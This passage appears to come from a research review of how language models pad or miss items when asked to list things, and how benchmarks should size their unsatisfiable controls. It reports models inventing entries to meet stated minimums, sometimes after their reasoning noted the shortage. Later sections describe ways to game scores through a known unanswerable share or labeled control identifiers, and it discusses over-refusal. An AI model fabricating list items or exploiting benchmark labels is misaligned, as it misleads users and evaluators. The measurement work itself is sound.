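In tests of ten systems, between 2 and 12 percent of replies listed every correct item and at least one false one. Some of the highest rates came from the stronger systems, because they more often listed every correct item, and only those replies could be counted in this group. Of the replies that listed every correct item, between 10 and 21 percent also included a false one, depending on the system, and the stronger systems had no clear advantage.

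Some of these cases have a cause other than a failure to stop. In one task, GPT-5 Pro had to list the botanists with papers in a certain library who had never held the Sherardian professorship of botany. It found the right collection of botanists but didn't remove those who had held the post. Gupta and colleagues class this as a stopping failure, but the model had failed to apply a constraint.

Models don't always list too many items. In Jeong's Korean benchmark, models have to list every member of a defined group without being told how many there are. GPT-5.5 had a precision of 85 percent and a recall of 86 percent on membership, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 71 percent for both. Neither model systematically added members or left them out.

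In some tasks, missing items are a larger problem than extra ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and asked for those with a simple property, such as a double letter. The models were much better at judging single words than at picking out the whole set, and their main error was leaving words out. They had to answer in one pass, without reasoning first. After each entry, a model writing a list this way either adds another or stops, and it can't inspect the candidates it hasn't written, so it can stop too early as well as too late.

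An unsatisfiable query can reveal extra items in a model's list but not missing ones, because the correct list is empty. Detecting missing items requires solvable controls. Missing items are also harder for a reviewer to notice. Chen and colleagues planted both kinds of error in lists and found that models detected the extra items six to seven times as often as the missing ones.

### How much each cause contributes

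The effects of stated numbers and output formats are well established, because the experiments changed only the number or the format for the same document. Their size depends on the model. GPT-5.5 invented almost nothing in prose but always invented something in required fields, while a stated number barely affected the two Gemini models.

For the open-weight models, most of the false entries on empty documents would probably have appeared without such pressure. In Barali and Paudel's test, the rate was 34.9 percent with no number, more than four fifths of the 42.3 percent with a shown minimum. Most of the false entries depended on the pressure only when the minimum was enforced, which raised the rate to 82.4 percent. Usman's study also supports this, since open-weight models invented a reaction 91 percent of the time when they answered in prose, with no form to fill in.

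A habit of writing long lists does not explain all of the extra entries. When the prompt gave no number, nearly two thirds of them were real text of the wrong kind, so the models may have misjudged what counts as a request. "List all the requests" also implies that there are some. A designer could test the effect of this wording by comparing it with "Does this email contain any requests? If so, list them". Yang made a similar comparison and found that telling models a passage contained errors had little effect on most models, but all of those passages did contain errors.

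Scoring rules that reward guessing could have encouraged the habit during training. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

### What reduces padding

The simplest remedy is to leave the minimum out of the schema. If it has to stay, the prompt can include a line such as "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." Adding this line reduced over-count to 31.0 percent, slightly below the rate when the prompt gave no number. But the share of true items that models missed rose to 24.3 percent, from 17.0 percent with no number. The line also worked less well on some of the larger hosted models. Kimi K3, Qwen3-235B and two DeepSeek models still wrote longer lists than they did with no number.

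Allowing models to use "N/A" when a minimum number of items was enforced lowered over-count from 90.1 to 51.0 percent. The two smallest models hardly used the option and still padded more than 80 percent of their lists. Ministral 3 14B used it too readily. Its over-count fell from 97.2 to 24.3 percent, but the share of true items it missed rose from 9.9 to 29.4 percent. A test with only empty documents would have shown the drop in over-count but not the rise in missed items.

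One advantage of an enforced minimum is that it led to the fewest missed items, at 8.6 percent, because a longer list is more likely to include everything. That may suit a user who will check every entry by hand.

Usman tried an instruction telling models not to infer people's feelings. In an earlier version of the task, where models answered in prose, it cut invention from 39 to 4 percent. When models had to fill in required fields, it had no effect on four of the six tested, including GPT-5.5, though there were only ten trials per model. A developer who tests such an instruction on prose answers therefore can't assume that it will work with required fields.

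Over-counting increased when models were asked again. Software that checks a reply against a schema often sends a failed reply back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this once for every list shorter than the minimum shown to the model. Over-count among these lists rose from 10.0 to 69.0 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, from 14.0 to 78.3 percent for Kimi K3, and from 11.2 to 44.0 percent for Gemma 4 31B. For most of these lists, a length below the minimum had been correct. The researchers didn't test adding a note to the error message that fewer items were acceptable.

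Letting the model reason first didn't help either, which fits AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason made them abstain less. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-9B's over-count under a shown minimum rose from 43–47 percent to 81–83 percent. Kimi K3's lists also grew longer, though that comparison also changed the randomness setting. Gemma 4 31B's lists stayed about the same length. In 88 to 89 percent of the cases where Qwen3.5-9B padded the list, its reasoning had mentioned the shortage of items, judging by a search for telltale phrases.

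## What share of a benchmark should be unsatisfiable?

In KITAB, about 8 percent of the queries with one book constraint have no answer. In other benchmarks the share ranges from 6 to 100 percent, mainly because designers add such queries for different reasons. Some want a small control inside a general benchmark, some want a balanced set that tests whether a model can tell when to answer, and others want a set devoted to abstention.

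### Documented shares

Small sets of controls also appear in tests of computer-use agents. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks for agents that operate a real computer with mouse and keyboard. Thirty are infeasible because they need a feature that the software has dropped or never had, though real users had asked about it. An agent gets credit for these only if it ends with a special "FAIL" action.

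*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about a user's long history of chats with an assistant. These include 30 that the researchers rewrote to contain a false premise, so that the right reply is "I don't know".

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model can choose the right function (a small program it can run) for a user's request. In one category, no available function fits and the model should call nothing. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports 240 examples in this category. One is "Find out about traffic laws in Texas", for which a model wrongly called `lawsuit_search`. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports about 2,000 examples in the whole benchmark. These figures give a share of about 12 percent, but they are two years apart and the benchmark may have grown in between.

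For TREC 2001, NIST lists 49 questions with no known answer and eight that it removed from scoring. The question numbers on these lists run from 901 to 1392, so the scored set probably had about 490 questions.

| Purpose | Benchmark | Unsatisfiable | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small control | KITAB, two book constraints | about 36 | 4,750 | 0.76% |
| Small control | LongMemEval | 30 | 500 | 6.0% |
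| Small control | KITAB, one book constraint | about 658 | 8,239 | 7.99% |
| Small control | OSWorld | 30 | 369 | 8.1% |
| Small control | TREC 2001 | 49 | about 490 | about 10% |
| Small control | Berkeley leaderboard | 240 | about 2,000 | about 12% |
| Range of list lengths | Barali and Paudel | 105 | 558 | 18.8% |
| Decision to answer | SQuAD 2.0, training set | 43,498 | 130,319 | 33.4% |
| Decision to answer | SQuAD 2.0, test set | 4,332 | 8,862 | 48.9% |
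| Decision to answer | KITAB, single-book test | 200 | 400 | 50.0% |
| Decision to answer | SQuAD 2.0, development set | 5,945 | 11,873 | 50.1% |
| Abstention | Dasu and colleagues | 270 | 361 | 74.8% |
| Abstention | PhantomBench | 62,411 | 62,411 | 100% |

The figure for Dasu and colleagues is somewhat too high because it includes a family of about 46 requests that mostly allow a sensible answer. Without that family, the unsatisfiable share is about 62 percent.

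### Where the shares come from

None of these authors seems to argue for a particular share. Abdin and colleagues and Wu and colleagues state their shares without giving a reason, and Dasu and colleagues don't explain why they made 91 solvable controls. Several other shares are by-products of how the designers built the data.

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues dropped every article without unanswerable questions from the development and test sets, which left roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They kept all 442 articles in the training set, although only 285 had unanswerable questions, so only a third of the training questions are unanswerable. Barali and Paudel wanted each of their nine sets to have 15 documents for each number of items from zero to three. Two sets had no documents with zero items, and the other seven had 15 each, for a total of 105.

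The TREC share is arguably the most realistic. According to NIST's *TREC 2001 QA Data* (2002), the questions came from the search logs of MSN Search and Ask Jeeves, so the 10 percent reflects what people asked and what a collection of newspaper articles happened to contain. The rate was similar in NewsQA, a reading dataset whose question writers saw only a summary of each news article. 9.5 percent of their questions had no answer in the full text, and the final dataset omits those questions.

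The share of queries without an answer depends on the collection as well as on the users, so these two rates don't establish that a tenth of all real queries lack one. A larger archive would have answered more of the TREC questions. Barali and Paudel say they did not measure how often real documents contain fewer items than requested.

### How the share affects the total score

Let u be the share of unsatisfiable queries, a the score on the solvable queries and b the score on the unsatisfiable ones. The total score is

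(1 − u)a + ub.

Suppose a model scores 70 percent on the solvable queries and u is 8 percent. Its total is 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 100 = 72.4 percent if it passes every control, and 64.4 percent if it fails them all. A modest improvement on the solvable queries could offset this difference of only 8 points.

A low share of unsatisfiable queries can make an improvement look like a loss. Suppose a developer changes a model so that its pass rate rises by 50 percentage points on unsatisfiable queries but falls by 5 points on solvable ones because of over-refusal. If 8 percent of the benchmark is unsatisfiable, the total score falls by 0.6 points (0.08 × 50 − 0.92 × 5 = −0.6). If half is unsatisfiable, it rises by 22.5 points.

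For this reason, a designer should report b separately, as the Berkeley leaderboard does. *Hammer* (2024) reproduces the leaderboard's standings from September 2024. GPT-4-0125-Preview ranked first with 85.79 percent overall but scored 61.35 percent on requests that no function fitted. GPT-4o mini ranked fifth with 83.35 percent overall but scored 79.20 percent on those requests. Someone building a system that often receives requests outside its scope might reasonably prefer GPT-4o mini.

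That leaderboard's overall score is a weighted average of category scores. For such a score, u in the formula is the weight given to the controls, which may differ from their share of the queries.

A model that answers "none" to everything has accuracy a = 0 on satisfiable queries and b = 1 on unsatisfiable ones, so its total score is u, the share of queries that are unsatisfiable. Always abstaining therefore scores 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, where 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions (48.9 percent) are unanswerable.

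On a very hard benchmark, an agent with no skill can get a competitive score even if only a small share of the tasks is unsatisfiable. An agent that declares every OSWorld task infeasible would score 30/369, or 8.1 percent. Xie and colleagues reported results for 26 combinations of model and input format in 2024, and 21 scored less than that. The best reached 12.24 percent, and human participants reached 72.36 percent. The 8.1 percent matters less for the ranking as agents improve, but the early agents' total scores were hard to interpret without a separate score for the infeasible tasks.

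### How many controls are enough?

If a model fails a share p of n unsatisfiable queries, the 95 percent margin of error on that failure rate is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is widest when p is 50 percent. At that rate, the margin for KITAB's 36 jointly unsatisfiable queries is 1.96 × √(0.25/36) ≈ 0.16, so the true failure rate could plausibly be from 34 to 66 percent. For the 658 unsatisfiable queries with one book constraint, the margin is about 4 percentage points.

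The formula does not work when a model has no failures in the sample, because it gives a margin of zero. It is better to ask how high the true failure rate could be before a perfect score became unlikely. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in 36 queries is (1 − p)³⁶, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 8 percent. A model that fails on one unsatisfiable query in thirteen could therefore still get a perfect score on 36 controls.

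| Number of controls | Example | Margin at a 50% failure rate | Upper 95% bound if no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | OSWorld, LongMemEval | ±18 points | 9.5% |
| 36 | KITAB, two book constraints | ±16 points | 8.0% |
| 105 | Barali and Paudel | ±10 points | 2.8% |
| 240 | Berkeley leaderboard | ±6 points | 1.2% |
| 658 | KITAB, one book constraint | ±4 points | 0.5% |
| 5,945 | SQuAD 2.0, development set | ±1 point | 0.05% |

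Controls make up 8.1 percent of OSWorld and 7.99 percent of KITAB's one-constraint queries, but the margins of error are 18 and 4 points. The number of controls therefore matters more than their share. For a margin of 5 points, a designer needs about 385 controls, whether they make up 8 percent of a benchmark with 4,800 queries or half of one with 770.

Comparing models takes more controls than measuring one. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports that three models, each trained on a different dataset, wrongly called a function in 17, 11 and 6 of 240 examples where none fitted. The gap between 17 and 11 is 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so it could easily be chance. The gap between 17 and 6 is 4.6 points, slightly more than its margin of error. These calculations treat the three sets of errors as independent.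 Since all three models were tested on the same examples, comparing them example by example could be more precise.

In Barali and Paudel's results, showing a minimum had a 7.4-point effect on 105 empty documents, with a 95 percent interval from 5.6 to 9.2. The interval is narrow for so few documents because they used such pairing, comparing each model with itself on the same document, and averaged over eight models. The interval is for that average, and intervals for single models would be wider.

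Related queries carry less information than the same number of independent ones. KITAB often has several queries about the same author, and a model that knows nothing about that author may fail on all of them. PhantomBench has more than 62,000 invented names, which would give a margin of error of 0.4 points if they were independent, but many share a pattern such as "Battle for". Barali and Paudel allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related documents, such as excerpts from one meeting, when they calculated their confidence intervals.

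Grading errors can also obscure the results from a small set of controls. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, ran one memory system twice on LongMemEval and got 479 and 475 correct answers out of 500. A rival system, Chronos, had published a score of 478. Two language models then judged the answers from the first run. They disagreed on 5 of the 30 abstention questions, which make up 6 percent of the test, and on 2 of the other 470 questions. The grading of those five abstention questions could decide which system ranks higher.

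### The case for a low share

The main argument for a low share is that most questions people ask have answers. A benchmark with few unsatisfiable queries has a total score that better reflects what a user would experience, and leaves more room for the ordinary queries that most benchmarks exist to test.

The share also determines how far a user can trust the reply "none". A model might correctly abstain on 90 percent of unsatisfiable queries and wrongly abstain on 15 percent of solvable ones. If 80 of 1,000 queries are unsatisfiable, it gives 72 correct "none" replies and 138 wrong ones, so only 34 percent are right. If 500 are unsatisfiable, it gives 450 correct ones and 75 wrong ones, so 86 percent are right. A developer who relied on the balanced test would greatly overestimate how often the reply is right in ordinary use.

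This is a strong reason to calculate scores at a realistic share, but a weaker reason to build the benchmark with that share. If the designer publishes the two abstention rates separately, readers can calculate the 34 percent, or the figure for any other share. The benchmark can then contain as many controls as are needed for precise estimates.

### The case for a high share

When the total number of queries is limited, a higher share of unsatisfiable queries makes the result on those controls more precise. With 1,000 queries and a share of 8 percent, the margin of error is 11 points for the 80 controls and 3 points for the 920 solvable queries. An even split gives a margin of 4 points for both. KITAB's designers could generate more controls by program with little effort. Xie and colleagues spent about 1,800 person-hours on 369 tasks, or nearly five hours per task, so adding hundreds of infeasible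 tasks would have taken considerable work.

A high share also reduces the reward for always answering. A model that never abstains can score at most 1 − u, where u is the unsatisfiable share. That limit is 92 percent when u is 8 percent and 50 percent when u is 50 percent. This matters if Kalai and colleagues are right that developers tune their models to total scores on well-known benchmarks.

When more than half of the queries are unsatisfiable, a model scores higher by always abstaining than by always answering. A model that refuses everything would score 100 percent on PhantomBench, so Jung and Gonen had to test real concepts separately to see whether models abstained selectively. With an even split, neither a model that always answers nor one that always abstains can exceed 50 percent. One half is therefore a sensible share for testing the decision to answer, especially if each unsatisfiable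 query is paired with a solvable one.

### Exploiting a known share

A model can use the share of unsatisfiable queries as a clue to whether a query has an answer. Suppose it can't recall a fitting title for any of the unsatisfiable book queries or for 30 percent of the solvable ones. If 80 of 1,000 queries are unsatisfiable, it recalls no title for 80 + 276 = 356 of them, and only 22 percent of those have no answer. If 500 are unsatisfiable, it recalls no title for 650, and 77 percent of those have no answer. A prompt stating that half of the queries have no answer could therefore raise the model's score by encouraging it to reply "none" whenever it recalls no title, without improving its knowledge of books.

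Developers can achieve something similar by tuning. The systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when that probability exceeded a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each system its best score on the development set, where half the questions are unanswerable, and then used it on the test set, where the share is almost the same. This worked slightly better than taking the most probable option, which they suggest may be because the share in the training data is different. This method is standard practice, but it tunes the system to the benchmark's share of unanswerable questions, so the same system might abstain too often for users whose questions nearly always have answers.

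Sometimes the controls are labeled. *DeferMem* (2026) notes that the identifiers of LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions end in "_abs". A program that received the identifier with the question could pass all 30 without reading the chats. Chanhnourack guarded against a related problem by renaming the question identifiers and checking that the memory system still selected the same passages.

Designers can make it harder to tune a model to the share of unsatisfiable queries by keeping the final test set's share secret or by using several test sets with different shares. They can also measure how much a model relies on the share by running the same queries twice, telling the model once that 5 percent have no answer and once that half have none. If being told the higher share makes the model reply "none" more often to both solvable and unsatisfiable queries, the model is responding to the stated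 share rather than to what it knows about the books.
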